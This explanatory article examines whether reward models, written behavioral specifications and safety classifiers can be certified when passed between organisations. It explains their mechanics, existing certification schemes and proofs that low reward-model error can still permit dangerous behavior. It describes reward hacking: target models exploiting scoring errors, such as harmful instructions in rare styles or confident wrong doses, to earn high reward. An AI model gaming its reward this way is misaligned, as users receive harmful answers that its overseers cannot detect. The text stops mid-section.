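# Certifying Reward Models, Behavioral Specifications and Classifiers as Tradeable Components

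## What are reward models, behavioral specifications and classifiers, and how do they change hands?

Large language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learn to predict text. This makes them fluent but not helpful or safe, so developers train them further and add filters. Much of that work uses three kinds of component. A *reward model* scores another model's outputs, and developers use the scores to train that model or to choose among its answers. A *behavioral specification* is a written statement of how an AI model should behave, and a constitution is one kind. A *classifier* labels a running system's inputs or outputs, for example as allowed or harmful.

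One organisation can build such a component and another can use it, often with a model the maker has never seen. The party that supplies the component is its *seller*, even if no money changes hands, and the party that uses it is the *integrator*. The *target model* is the model that the component trains, steers or filters. Buyers of parts in many industries rely on a *certificate*, an independent body's statement that a named version of something meets stated requirements under stated conditions. It is an open question whether a certificate for one of these AI components could still mean anything after the component moves to a new target model. The answer depends partly on how the components work.

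### From ranked answers to a score

People struggle to give an answer a numerical score, but they can usually pick the better of two, so reward models are trained on comparisons. Each training example contains a prompt, an answer that a rater preferred, and an answer that the rater rejected. The rater may be a person, though *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) describes such data as noisy and often produced by other language models. To build the reward model, the developer typically takes an existing language model and replaces the part that outputs the next word with a single layer that outputs one number (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, 2026).

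A formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 links the numbers to the rankings. Write *r*(*x*, *y*) for the score of answer *y* to prompt *x*, with *y*⁺ for the preferred answer and *y*⁻ for the rejected one. The probability that a rater prefers *y*⁺ is then

$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y^+)}}{e^{r(x,y^+)} + e^{r(x,y^-)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

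If the two answers score 3 and 1, the gap is 2 and the formula gives about an 88% chance that the rater picks the higher-scoring one. Scores of 103 and 101 give the same 88%. Training adjusts the reward model's weights (the numbers inside the network) to reduce the loss, −log σ(gap), across all the pairs. A pair with a gap of 2 in the right direction has a loss of about 0.13, compared with about 2.13 for the same gap in the wrong direction, so the pairs the model ranks wrongly account for most of the adjustment to the weights.

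A raw score has no meaning by itself because the formula uses only the differences between scores, so a certifier could not declare that any answer scoring above 5 is safe. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on score differences and concludes that developers have to judge a reward model by its accuracy on new pairs, its calibration and the behavior it produces downstream.

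Developers use this recipe in both modest and very large projects. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report from the chip maker NVIDIA, describes a reward model built from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a Chinese language model with 72 billion weights. The reward model did best after a single pass through the human rankings. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), Liu, Zeng and colleagues gathered 40 million ranked pairs, kept 26 million, and used them to train eight reward models with between 0.6 billion and 8 billion weights. Human annotators checked a small core of that data under a strict protocol, and language models labelled far more of it, using the human examples as a reference.

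A newer design, the *generative* reward model, writes out its reasoning before it gives a score. Developers disagree about how much this helps. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), another NVIDIA report, cites several studies in which generative reward models generalise better than Bradley-Terry models and are harder for the target model to game. Liu and colleagues found that their plain Bradley-Terry models beat generative ones on the standard benchmarks. Both findings could be right, since ranking benchmark pairs correctly is a different test from remaining reliable during training.

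### From a score to a trained model

The score becomes useful in a second stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, set out the usual procedure. The integrator starts from a language model that has already learned from examples of good answers, and keeps a frozen copy of it. The model receives a prompt and writes one or more answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm nudges the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Over many prompts, this pushes the model towards the maximum of

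$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

π_θ is the target model, which reinforcement learning calls the policy, and π_ref is the frozen copy. The first term is the average score of the target model's answers, and the second is a penalty for drifting from the frozen copy. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π_θ/π_ref) over the target model's current answers. It is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as the target model favours answers that the frozen copy rarely produces. The coefficient λ sets how heavily drift is penalised. With λ at 0.1, an answer that has become twenty times more likely than it was at the start loses about 0.3 points of reward.

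Razin and colleagues say the penalty is meant to preserve what the model learned earlier. It also limits *overoptimization*, in which too much training against a reward model keeps raising scores while real quality falls. This can happen because *r* is a proxy for what people would want on reflection, which nobody can write down.

Razin and colleagues describe the first step as training *or selecting* a reward model, because an integrator can use one that somebody else has published instead of training their own. A seller supplies only *r* in the formula. The integrator chooses the starting model, the prompts, λ and the length of training, all of which affect how the resulting model behaves.

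An integrator can also use a reward model without any training, which leaves the target model's weights unchanged. The target model writes, say, sixteen answers, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. The reward model therefore has to run every time a user asks something.

### How a constitution enters training

Publishing a behavioral specification does not by itself make a model follow it. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reported on 21 January that Anthropic, the company behind Claude, had released a new constitution and uses it directly in training. According to Anthropic, Claude uses the constitution to generate training material: texts that help a model learn what the document contains, conversations in which it would be relevant, answers in line with it, and rankings of possible answers. Anthropic can then train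 later versions of Claude on this material.

Reward models learn from ranked answers, so a constitution can shape a reward model if developers use its written principles, instead of human raters, to rank the answers. The generative reward model that NVIDIA (2026) released in June applies principles more directly. It takes them from the user along with two answers, and uses them to score the answers. Changing the principles therefore changes the scores without changing the model's weights.

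In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI says its behavioral specification, the Model Spec, is primarily for humans and calls it "an interface, not an implementation". Anthropic, by contrast, writes its constitution primarily for Claude. The Model Spec ranks instructions by who gave them. It contains a small set of hard rules that neither users nor outside developers can override, and a larger set of defaults that they can. It deliberately omits the training recipe, because the recipe may change while the desired behavior does not. OpenAI says its models do not yet fully match the text, and in March 2026 it published test scenarios for measuring the gap.

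Neither company treats its document as complete. Anthropic's constitution leaves room for more specific guidelines on matters such as medical advice and cybersecurity requests. Anthropic wrote it for its general-access models and notes that some of its specialised models do not fully fit it.

### How a classifier works at run time

Developers usually use reward models and specifications before releasing an assistant, while classifiers run during its conversations with users. An input classifier checks the user's request before it reaches the target model, and an output classifier checks the model's reply.

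*Shieldstral* (2026) describes a small classifier with an easily followed mechanism. It receives an instruction about how strict to be, a yes-or-no question such as whether a text promotes violence, and the text itself. The network produces one number for "yes" and one for "no", and the safety score is

$$s = \frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}} + e^{z_{\text{no}}}}$$

which is the Bradley-Terry arithmetic again, with two words in place of two answers. Above a threshold of 0.5 the text counts as a violation. An operator who wants a different policy writes a different question. That flexibility answers a real need: the same material may be proper in a tool for security researchers and deeply harmful on a mental-health platform.

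If a reply appears word by word, the user may read harmful text before a classifier can check the finished reply. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) presents an output classifier that gives a probability of harm after every token, which is a word or a fragment of one. It flags the reply if the probability reaches 0.975 at a single token or 0.70 at two in a row. The higher threshold catches short harmful answers, and the lower one catches gradual shifts, as when a harmless question about pesticide toxicity leads, several paragraphs in, to instructions for making the poison. Once set, the flag stays on. The classifier only sends this signal, and the integrator's software controls whether the reply is cut off, given a safe ending, or allowed to finish and passed to a reviewer.

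*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), on work at Google, also describes a way to save compute. A probe, which is a small classifier that works from the target model's internal activity, handles the clear cases. Cases that fall between two thresholds go to a language model, which takes more compute to run. Unlike classifiers that work from plain text, such as Shieldstral and HaloGuard, a probe can't simply be moved to another target model, because that model's internal activity looks different.

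Developers use specifications to build classifiers as well as reward models. Lenin and colleagues organised their classifier's training data around a constitution of 46 policies, divided into 490 categories and 2,940 subcategories. An integrator who downloads the classifier also adopts those policies, even without having read them.

### What makers give away

All three components are shared free of charge, though the terms differ somewhat. In March 2026 NVIDIA posted a generative reward model on Hugging Face, the main public repository for AI models, under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use. The model card, *Qwen3-Nemotron-235B-A22B-GenRM-2603* (2026), lists the Alibaba model it was built from, the kinds of ranked data used to train it, and the NVIDIA model it helped to train. Three months later NVIDIA released a successor along with the finished Nemotron 3 Ultra model, its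 intermediate versions and its training datasets, all of which are listed in the technical report, *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026).

NVIDIA also lets integrators use a reward model without holding a copy. Integrators send answers to *llama-3.1-nemotron-70b-reward* through a free online service and get scores back. NVIDIA describes the model as ready for commercial use, but users have to accept terms from Meta because NVIDIA built it on Llama.

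Such descent is common. Liu and colleagues found that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, used the same base model, directly or indirectly, or had learned from very similar data. A buyer comparing two leading products may well be comparing closely related models.

Safety classifiers come from more suppliers. *TRACE* (2026) lists downloadable ones from 2023 to 2026, including Meta's LlamaGuard, Google's ShieldGemma and the more recent YuFeng-XGuard. Their training sets range from 10,500 examples for ShieldGemma to 2.8 million for YuFeng-XGuard, and several Meta and Google classifiers were trained partly on in-house data. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, also released under Apache 2.0, applies whatever written policy the integrator gives it and shows its reasoning. Its page showed about 5,600 downloads in a month. Some developers do not release their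 classifiers. Lenin and colleagues note that the weights of Constitutional Classifiers, which Anthropic built to guard its own models, are not public.

A free release is also permanent. ROOST, a group that promotes open safety tools, praised OpenAI's classifier as a shared resource that nobody can withdraw. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this permanence as a concern for open-weight models in general. A certifier could cancel the certificate for a downloaded component, but copies would keep running.

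Specifications are the easiest of the three components to pass on. Anthropic released its constitution under CC0, which waives copyright so that anyone may use the text for any purpose without asking. OpenAI had done the same with the Model Spec in 2025 and invited developers to adapt it. The companies share only the wording and keep the synthetic conversations, rankings and training that turned it into behavior.

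### What AI companies pay for

None of the reward models above has a price. Buyers instead pay for a similar component, the *grader*, which usually comes with a *training environment*. This is a simulated workplace, such as a copy of a website or a spreadsheet program, in which an AI model attempts tasks. The grader scores each attempt, and the buyer uses the scores to train the model. Some graders are ordinary software, such as a test that checks whether a program runs. Others are language models that score the work against a written list of criteria, and these are effectively reward models under another name. iMerit's *Environments and Training Data for RL Gyms*, a seller's page from December 2026, offers environments together with tasks from experts and structured scoring criteria.

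Barber and Denain, writing in the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, gathered prices from 18 people in startups and AI laboratories. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000 each, and contracts are often worth six or seven figures a quarter. The sellers include specialised startups and older data-labelling companies such as Mercor and Surge. Exclusive rights cost four to five times as much as a non-exclusive sale, so buyers have a strong reason to accept that the same grader will also train their competitors' models.

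By autumn 2026 a very small firm could do well in this market. Shao (2026), in *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million*, reported that Halluminate, a nine-person firm that builds environments for financial work, had four of the five leading closed-model laboratories in the United States as paying customers. Its chief executive, Jerry Wu, said annualised revenue was in the mid-eight figures. He expects training data to become more specialised by industry, including in healthcare.

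Buyers reuse these products. According to SemiAnalysis, a research firm, OpenAI made one-time purchases of hundreds of simulated websites, often at about $20,000 each, and reuses them for future models. Mechanize, which sells reinforcement learning tasks, assumes in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* that each task is used five times across research and production runs, at about $480 of computing per use. So a grader that a laboratory buys for one model also shapes later models. The seller may never learn of this reuse. Barber and Denain report that environment companies often cannot see how customers use their products, and one founder told them that even the split between reinforcement learning and other uses would be hard to state.

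### The case of reward model version 2.1

Suppose a seller licenses a reward model, version 2.1, to other companies. A certifier tested it by using it to train one language model, model A, found the result acceptable and issued a certificate. An integrator then licenses version 2.1, uses it to train a different language model, model B, and offers model B to the public as an assistant. A user asks the assistant about a medicine, and it gives harmful advice, such as a dose well above the safe one.

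The case is invented, but much of it already exists. NVIDIA's model card from March 2026 lists a date and version number for its reward model and names the one model that NVIDIA trained with it. The card lists datasets of general chat and safety preferences, and it tells integrators that they need to test the reward model further on data from their own use case. Unlike the invented case, NVIDIA's example has no licence fee, certificate or injured user.

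The harm could have occurred without anyone lying or making an obvious mistake. The weights of version 2.1 did not change between the test and the harm, and what the certifier wrote about model A is still true. Several explanations would fit the facts. The ranked pairs may have included few medical questions, so that confident answers scored well whether or not they were correct. Model A may never have produced the kind of answer that model B drifted into, in which case the certifier would not have seen how version 2.1 scores it. The integrator may have set λ lower than the certifier did, or trained for longer. It may have used a published constitution without adding guidelines on medical advice. It may have run an output classifier that covers weapons and self-harm but has no category for incorrect doses.

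## What could a certificate for such a component say?

In the invented case, the certifier had tested version 2.1 only with model A. Model B then recommended a dangerous dose, and whether the certificate was wrong depends on its wording. If the certifier had attested only that the file was genuine, the certificate would still be correct. But describing version 2.1 as safe to train with would have claimed more than a test on a single model could justify.

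### Four claims of rising strength

A certifier could make four kinds of claim about a component. An *identity* claim is that the file is what the seller says it is. A *process* claim is that the seller made it in a stated way. A *performance* claim is that the component scored X on test Y. A *fitness* claim is that a model trained or filtered with it will behave acceptably.

Identity is the easiest claim to establish. The usual evidence is a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from a file. Changing a single weight changes the string, so an integrator can hash a downloaded file and compare the result with the hash on the certificate. This assumes that nobody tampered with the certificate in transit and that the integrator runs the same file it checked. An integrator that uses a reward model through an online service has no file to hash and must trust the provider about which version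 is running. An identity claim for a classifier should also cover the settings that affect its verdict, such as the question that the operator writes for Shieldstral or the two thresholds in HaloGuard.

To check a process claim, an auditor reads records such as data licences and training logs, which sellers may regard as trade secrets. ISO/IEC 42006 (International Organization for Standardization, 2025), which sets rules for bodies that certify how organisations manage AI, covers a similar difficulty. If certifiers can't do an adequate audit without seeing confidential material, they must tell the client that the audit can't go ahead until the two sides agree on access.

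A process claim assumes that the records are complete, and it is useful to a buyer worried about behavior only if the process predicts that behavior. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US standards agency NIST, uses water pipes to explain the difference between design and performance standards. A design standard might require copper of a given gauge and diameter, while a performance standard sets the pressure that the pipe must withstand and leaves the material to the manufacturer. Engineers know how the gauge of a copper pipe relates to its strength, but nobody has an equally dependable rule for predicting a model's behavior from the number of human-checked pairs in the data used to train its reward model.

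A performance claim needs a test report that names the version, the test, the number of items and the margin of error. It assumes that the test items resemble what the component will meet in use, and that the seller didn't train on them. The number of items matters a great deal when the failure is rare. Suppose the certifier reads 3,000 of model A's answers about medicines and finds no dangerous dose. The true rate could still be about 1 in 1,000, because at that rate a clean run of 3,000 answers has a 5% chance of happening:

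$$(1 - 0.001)^{3000} \approx 0.05$$

An assistant that answers a million such questions could then give about a thousand dangerous replies without contradicting the test.

A component with a good score can also be more useful in one service than in another. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 95% of harmful messages and 95% of harmless ones. If half of a service's messages are harmful, 95% of the classifier's alarms are correct. If one message in a thousand is harmful, the classifier raises about 51 alarms per thousand messages, and only about one of them is correct. The performance claim is true for both services, but the second operator might well find the classifier unusable.

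Buyers presumably want the fitness claim most, and it is much the hardest to support. Write *c* for the component, *m* for a target model, *s* for the settings (the prompts, the drift penalty λ, the length of training) and *T*(*c*, *m*, *s*) for the model or filtered service that results. With *R* as the standard of acceptable behavior, the claim is

$$\text{for every } m \in M \text{ and every } s \in S, \quad T(c, m, s) \text{ meets } R$$

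The sets *M* and *S* are the *conditions of use*, the models and settings that the claim covers. A certifier can test only some of the combinations and has to assume that the rest behave similarly. In the invented case, it tested one combination. It could have limited *M* to model A, but then the claim would have been well supported and useless to the company building model B. Adding a model to *M* makes the certificate more useful to buyers, but it also makes the claim less well supported unless the certifier tests that model too.

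The seller can't close this gap alone, since the integrator chooses *m* and *s*. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024), the report of an international working group, describes a general version of the problem. AI systems have many layers from many suppliers, with no well-developed account of who is responsible for which layer, so a certifier verifying a claim about a system may not know whom to ask.

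The table applies the four claims to each component, with invented details.

| Claim | Reward model | Constitution | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | These weights are version 2.1 | This text is the January 2026 edition | These weights, policy text and thresholds are version 3 |
| Process | The seller had licences for all the ranked answers | Doctors reviewed the section on medical advice | Two people labelled every training example |
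| Performance | It preferred the better answer in 92% of 2,000 new pairs | Raters applying the text agreed on 90% of test cases | It caught 95% of harmful replies in a named test set and flagged 1% of harmless ones |
| Fitness | Models trained with it, within the conditions of use, answer acceptably | Models trained on it, within the conditions of use, answer acceptably | Services that filter with it, within the conditions of use, let through acceptably few harmful replies |

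The constitution fits the table least well, because there is little to measure between the process claim and the fitness claim. A text produces no outputs, so it has no score of its own. Agreement among raters would show that the wording is clear, but they could agree perfectly about a bad rule. Any score from OpenAI's test scenarios for its Model Spec measures a particular model together with the text.

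A stronger claim doesn't necessarily include the weaker ones. For example, a certifier can measure a reward model's accuracy without knowing where the training data came from. But every claim has to identify the file it describes, because a score is useless to a buyer who can't tell which file was tested.

### From application to withdrawal

Certification starts with a standard, the document that sets the requirements. ISO publishes many standards but does not certify anything itself, as its *Conformity assessment* explains. Separate certification bodies do that, and accreditation bodies, such as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service, check that the certifiers are competent and impartial.

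Product certifiers follow an international standard, ISO/IEC 17065, *Conformity assessment — Requirements for bodies certifying products, processes and services*. Under this standard, a certifier receives an application, evaluates the product, reviews the results and decides whether to certify it. The certifier then lists the certified product in a public directory, keeps it under surveillance and, if necessary, withdraws the certification.

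The Age Check Certification Scheme's *ACCS 1:2025 Certification Scheme for Age Assurance Systems and Components* (2025), a British scheme for software that checks or estimates people's ages, sets out this sequence unusually explicitly. The seller first defines what it wants certified, including the version, the intended places and purposes of use, any exclusions, and the kinds of attack it expects. Auditors examine the seller's documents and test plan. At a second stage, they compare the reported results with the raw data, repeat some tests where they can, watch the software run and interview staff. Reviewers who took no part in the audit or testing then examine the evidence. A certification officer, also independent of that work, can then grant the certificate, grant it with conditions, defer it or refuse it.

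The certificate comes with a schedule that separates what the certifier has certified from what it has not, including untested contexts and unsupported claims. An integrator who read such a schedule for version 2.1 would have seen that model B was not on it.

The certificate lasts for three years at most. Auditors return every year for *surveillance*, which Carnahan and Phelps describe as repeating the assessment work so that the original statement stays valid. Between visits, the seller must report any major change within 30 days. A change counts as major if, for example, it alters the declared accuracy level or adds a new context of use. If the seller does not report a major change, the certifier can suspend the certificate, narrow it or withdraw it.

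All of this requires a suitable standard. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a coffee pot, where a standard that covers only the cord can't establish that the pot is electrically safe, because the heating element could also be at fault. A standard that tested a reward model only on ranked pairs would have a similar gap, because it would leave out what happens during training. Someone also has to decide what counts as acceptable. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's working group argues that standards bodies are the wrong place to settle what responsible AI should aim for, and that governments should lead. A certifier asked to approve a constitution could check whether the text was clear and complete, but to call it a *good* constitution, the certifier would have to take a position on how an AI model ought to behave.

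### Audits, benchmark scores and sellers' declarations

An audit gathers evidence by comparing records with requirements, and a certifier may then use that evidence to decide whether to issue a certificate. An auditor who found that half of a reward model's training records were missing, and accurately reported it, would have done a good audit.

A benchmark score is also evidence. IBM Research's *IBM's safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* reported that the company's Granite Guardian classifiers held six of the top ten places on GuardBench, a collection of 40 datasets assembled by researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Many components lack an independent measurement like this. But a high rank doesn't establish that a classifier is good enough for a particular job, because every classifier in the ranking could be inadequate for it.

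A *supplier's declaration of conformity* is a seller's own statement that its product meets the requirements. Some companies call this self-certification. The International Accreditation Forum, an association of accreditation bodies that closed at the start of 2026, rejected that phrase in *Self-Certification Is Not a Real Thing* (2017), arguing that a certificate has to come from an independent, accredited body. Carnahan and Phelps say declarations generally suit products where failure would do little harm, where penalties deter false claims, or where someone can take bad products off the market. A downloadable reward model fits the last condition poorly because nobody can recall the copies. NVIDIA's description of its hosted reward model as ready for commercial use is an informal statement of this general kind, backed only by NVIDIA.

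### What existing AI schemes certify

The best-known AI certificate applies to organisations. It is based on ISO/IEC 42001, which sets requirements for an *AI management system*, meaning the policies, objectives and processes through which an organisation develops, provides or uses AI. A seller of reward models could obtain the certificate by showing that it assesses risks, assigns responsibilities and keeps proper records. This is a broad process claim, covering how the company works in general rather than how it made a particular version of a model. Under ISO/IEC 42006, the certificate must carry a notice that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. A company may still use it in a separate product certification to avoid repeating the same checks.

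Fairly Trained, an organisation that certifies AI companies for how they obtain their training data, comes closer to certifying a component. *Updating our individual model certification* explains that one product may contain several models trained on different data. An image generator might combine a text encoder, an autoencoder and the network that produces the picture, some of them from other companies. A company can have one of these models certified without the rest, but must tell users which parts are and are not certified. Jen, a music platform, obtained certification for its audio models, and Kits AI for its voice and instrument models.

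A reward model could presumably qualify for something similar. The claim would still be true after a sale, because using a reward model to train model B does not change the data that the reward model learned from. But the claim covers only the licensing of that data. A reward model built entirely from licensed answers could still give high scores to confidently stated medical errors, and model B's own training data might be unlicensed.

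AIUC-1 is a standard from the company AIUC for AI agents, which are systems that take actions such as sending emails or changing customer records. *What is AIUC-1?* (Sigman, 2026) describes how certification works; Sigman's employer, Schellman, carries out such assessments. AIUC first looks for gaps in the applicant's policies and safeguards and helps to close them. It then tests the agent against attacks and for failures such as invented facts, leaked data and unsafe use of tools. An audit against the standard follows. Most organisations finish in four to eight weeks. The certificate lasts 12 months, with new technical tests at least every three months, according to *AIUC-1 Certification*, a page from Fin, which sells customer service agents.

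Sigman contrasts AIUC-1, which applies to a specific deployment, with ISO/IEC 42001, which applies to the whole organisation. AIUC-1 is therefore the closest of these schemes to a fitness claim, but it does this by testing the finished system, after the integrator has chosen the model, the filters and the settings. AIUC would test a purchased classifier as part of that system, and the applicant's checks on its suppliers also count towards the certificate, but the seller would have no certificate for the classifier itself to show to the next customer.

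The European Union's AI Act relies on *harmonised standards*, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. A company that follows one is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements of the Act. Those requirements cover high-risk AI systems and general-purpose models, and the Act has no separate category for reward models or constitutions. Providers of many high-risk systems assess their own compliance, so the result is closer to a supplier's declaration than to a certificate. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's working group wrote in 2024 that the Act depends on a well-developed certification system, which it judged almost ready but not yet running.

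None of these four schemes certifies the behavior of a reward model, a constitution or a safety classifier on its own. Such certification is possible in principle, and *RAI Certification*, from Australia's national science agency CSIRO, includes components among the things that could be certified. The independent work on safety classifiers that is easy to find consists of tests and benchmarks. A private or little-known scheme could still exist for reward models and constitutions.

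The most developed of these tests comes from NSS Labs (2026), which published a method in April for testing *AI protection systems*, products that filter and monitor an AI model from outside. The tests use hundreds of thousands of attack variations, not all of which vendors see in advance. The tests cover eight areas, including resistance to attack, accuracy in enforcing policies, and integration across models. NSS Labs tests each product on the features its vendor advertises and doesn't aim to name a winner. The results would give a certifier good evidence for a performance claim, but someone would still have to set a pass mark and keep checking later versions.

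### Certified age estimators and fingerprint readers

Certifiers already approve AI components by name outside language models. The Age Check Certification Scheme certifies age estimators, which guess a person's age from, for example, a photograph of their face. These are classifiers of a sort, although they label people instead of text. The scheme's register entry *Privately SA* gives exact version numbers for that company's products, 1.10.28 for one and 1.16.9 for a family of others, with a certificate valid until April 2029.

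The scheme has four levels of performance. *Basic* requires at least 80% accuracy on at least 30 people and suits only low-risk uses. *Strict* requires at least 99% on at least 3,000. The sample size matters as much as the accuracy. If software is right about 24 people out of 30, the 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy is about 63% to 90%. If it is right about 2,970 out of 3,000, the interval is roughly 98.6% to 99.3%. The scheme requires test reports to include these intervals.

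A certificate can also depend on a setting. In December 2020, Biometric Update's *Yoti's AI-powered age estimation software earns independent certification* reported that the scheme had certified Yoti's software as able to recognise, with up to 98.86% reliability, that an 18-year-old is under 25. The certificate held only with an uncertainty limit of 4.6 years in place. To account for customers who change such settings, the current rules require sellers to guard against configurations that would undermine the certified result. Auditors report on each component separately and then, if the seller wants a whole system certified, check that the parts work together.

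Certificates for safety classifiers could include much of this, such as the version numbers, exclusions and fixed thresholds. But an age test can check each answer against a date of birth, whereas whether a reply about medicines is harmful depends on a written policy, and two reasonable policies may differ. The comparison is even weaker for reward models, because a target model changes in response to the reward model's scores, while a face stays the same however the software scores it.

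Under the *Biometric Component Certification Process and Requirements* of the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets standards for signing in without passwords, a company can have a biometric component, such as a fingerprint or face recogniser, certified separately from the device that will contain it. The company writes an *allowed integration document*, which lists the changes a buyer may need to make to fit the component into a device. An accredited laboratory tests the component on live people and must confirm that none of the listed changes would stop it from meeting the requirements. The device then goes through its own certification, and at the higher security levels a device that uses biometrics must contain a certified component.

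A similar document for version 2.1 could list the permitted starting models, the lowest λ, the longest training run and the subjects the prompts may cover. The seller could draft it in an afternoon, but the laboratory would have to confirm that the reward model produces acceptable behavior under all the listed conditions, including with starting models the laboratory had never trained.

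## Why does a good test score not settle how the next model turns out?

Training a new model for every combination on such a list would be expensive, so a laboratory would presumably prefer to test the reward model on its own. The usual test measures *accuracy*, which is how often the reward model gives the better of two answers the higher score, using pairs where the better answer is already known. If accuracy predicted how a trained model would behave, every buyer could rely on the same cheap test.

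A reward model's test score does not reliably predict how well a language model trained with it will perform. *R-Align* (2026) used two generative reward models with similar accuracy on the standard benchmarks, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, to train the same language model, Qwen3-8B, under the same settings. The reward rose steadily in both runs. The model trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of general ability, science, coding and following instructions, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed on those tests.

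### A small average error can hide a large mistake

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, studied what a low test error can guarantee. Write *r* for the reward model and *r*\* for the true reward, the score that an answer deserves. The error is the average distance between the two, as a share of the full range of *r*\*:

$$\varepsilon = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\frac{|r(x,y)-r^*(x,y)|}{\max r^*-\min r^*}\right]$$

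Here *D* is the mix of prompts and answers on which the tester measures the error. Write *J*(π) for the average true reward that a model π earns. The *regret* of π is its shortfall from the best possible model, on a scale from 0 (the best) to 1 (the worst):

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi)=\frac{\max_{\pi'}J(\pi')-J(\pi)}{\max_{\pi'}J(\pi')-\min_{\pi'}J(\pi')}$$

An *error-regret mismatch* occurs when *r* has a low error on *D*, yet a model that maximises *r* has high regret.

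Half of the result is reassuring. If *D* gives every possible answer a nonzero probability, then for any regret *L* that the tester will tolerate, a low enough error guarantees that the trained model's regret stays below *L*. As the error approaches zero, *r* has to approach *r*\* everywhere, and eventually the same models come out best under both.

The trouble is how low the error must be. The guarantee that Fluri and colleagues prove applies only if, at the very least,

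$$\varepsilon < \frac{L}{\sqrt{2}}\cdot\min_{x,y} D(x,y)$$

and they show that their condition is within a factor of about 1.4 of the best possible. If the rarest answer makes up one in a million of the test data and the tester tolerates a regret of 0.1, the error has to be below about 7 in 100 million. Most of the answers that a language model could write are far rarer than one in a million, so no realistic test could establish this.

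The other half of the result starts from a fixed error. Suppose a certifier passes any reward model with an average error below 1% of the scoring range, using a test set of questions about medicines in which 0.5% of the answers recommend dangerous doses. A reward model could score every other answer correctly and give the dangerous doses the top score. Even if each of those scores were wrong by the full range, the average error would be only 0.5%, so the reward model would pass. A model that recommends a dangerous dose every time would then get the highest possible score from that reward model.

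In his summary of the work, Lukas Fluri gives the example of a chatbot whose reward model learns to penalise instructions for building a bomb. Harmful instructions can come in many styles, such as a rare language or a text with a cat emoji in place of every space. If one style hardly appears in the training data, the reward model can score harmful instructions in that style highly with almost no increase in its measured error. Collecting different data may not help. If the error limit is 1% and there are a hundred bad policies with no answers in common, no data set can give each of them more than 1% of its examples. So for any data set, a reward model can stay within the limit and still score at least one of the bad policies highly.

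These are worst-case results. A data set counts as unsafe if even one reward model that fits it would lead to high regret, however unlikely ordinary training is to produce that reward model. Fluri notes that deep learning often does better than the worst case, and he presents the results as only weak evidence that current methods are not ready for high-stakes uses. Still, a certifier can't easily dismiss the worst case. The results show that a low error figure can't rule out a hidden flaw in version 2.1, though they don't imply that it has one.

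### What the drift penalty changes

The penalty for drifting from the frozen copy is a form of *regularisation*. Fluri and colleagues find that it helps less than one might hope. With regularisation, a low enough error can guarantee that the trained model has less regret than the frozen copy, provided that the copy was not already optimal. Mismatches remain possible, but the proof requires the data to cover the bad behavior even more thinly than it does without regularisation.

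They also prove a version for RLHF, with ranked pairs and the KL penalty. It holds when every prompt has some bad answer that the frozen copy is very unlikely to write. Large language models probably meet this condition, since they spread tiny probabilities over an enormous number of possible answers.

The penalty is not enough to stop a model from exploiting a scoring error. With λ at 0.1, a model that moves all its probability onto an answer that started at one in a billion loses 0.1 × ln(10⁹), or about 2.1 points of reward. A Bradley-Terry score has no upper limit, so the reward model could mistakenly score that answer five points above the others, which would more than offset the penalty. The answer is so rare in the data that this mistake would hardly change the measured error.

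A real training run might never come across a one-in-a-billion answer. Fluri and colleagues analyse the model that scores best, but do not estimate how long training would take to find it. For more common flaws, how often the target model produces them before training matters a great deal, and this differs from one model to another.

### One flaw, two target models

Suppose version 2.1 always gives its highest score to answers with a particular flaw, such as stating a dose with complete confidence and no source. Model A writes such an answer 0.1% of the time and model B 5% of the time. The integrator trains neither model and simply shows users the best of sixteen answers, as scored by version 2.1. A flawed answer wins whenever at least one of the sixteen is flawed:

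$$1-(1-0.001)^{16}\approx 1.6\%\qquad\qquad 1-(1-0.05)^{16}\approx 56\%$$

The reward model and the settings are identical, but users of model B see the flaw in more than half of the answers.

An accuracy test on model A's answers would barely detect the problem, because only about 0.2% of random pairs, or 4 in a test of 2,000, would contain one flawed answer and one sound one. With model B's answers, 9.5% would, or 190 pairs. Even with model A, a flawed answer would win about 63% of the time if the integrator chose from 1,000 answers instead of sixteen.

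This is a reason to measure accuracy on the target model's own answers, and Razin and colleagues show how much difference that can make. They trained one reward model only on ranked answers from a public data set. It ranked 76% of answer pairs from that data set correctly, but only 59% of pairs written by their target model, Pythia-2.8B. Guessing would get 50%. Another reward model, trained on Pythia's own answers, ranked 63% of the public pairs and 66% of Pythia's pairs correctly. A buyer who compared the two on the public data would have chosen the one that was less accurate on Pythia's answers.

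### Correct rankings with scores too close together

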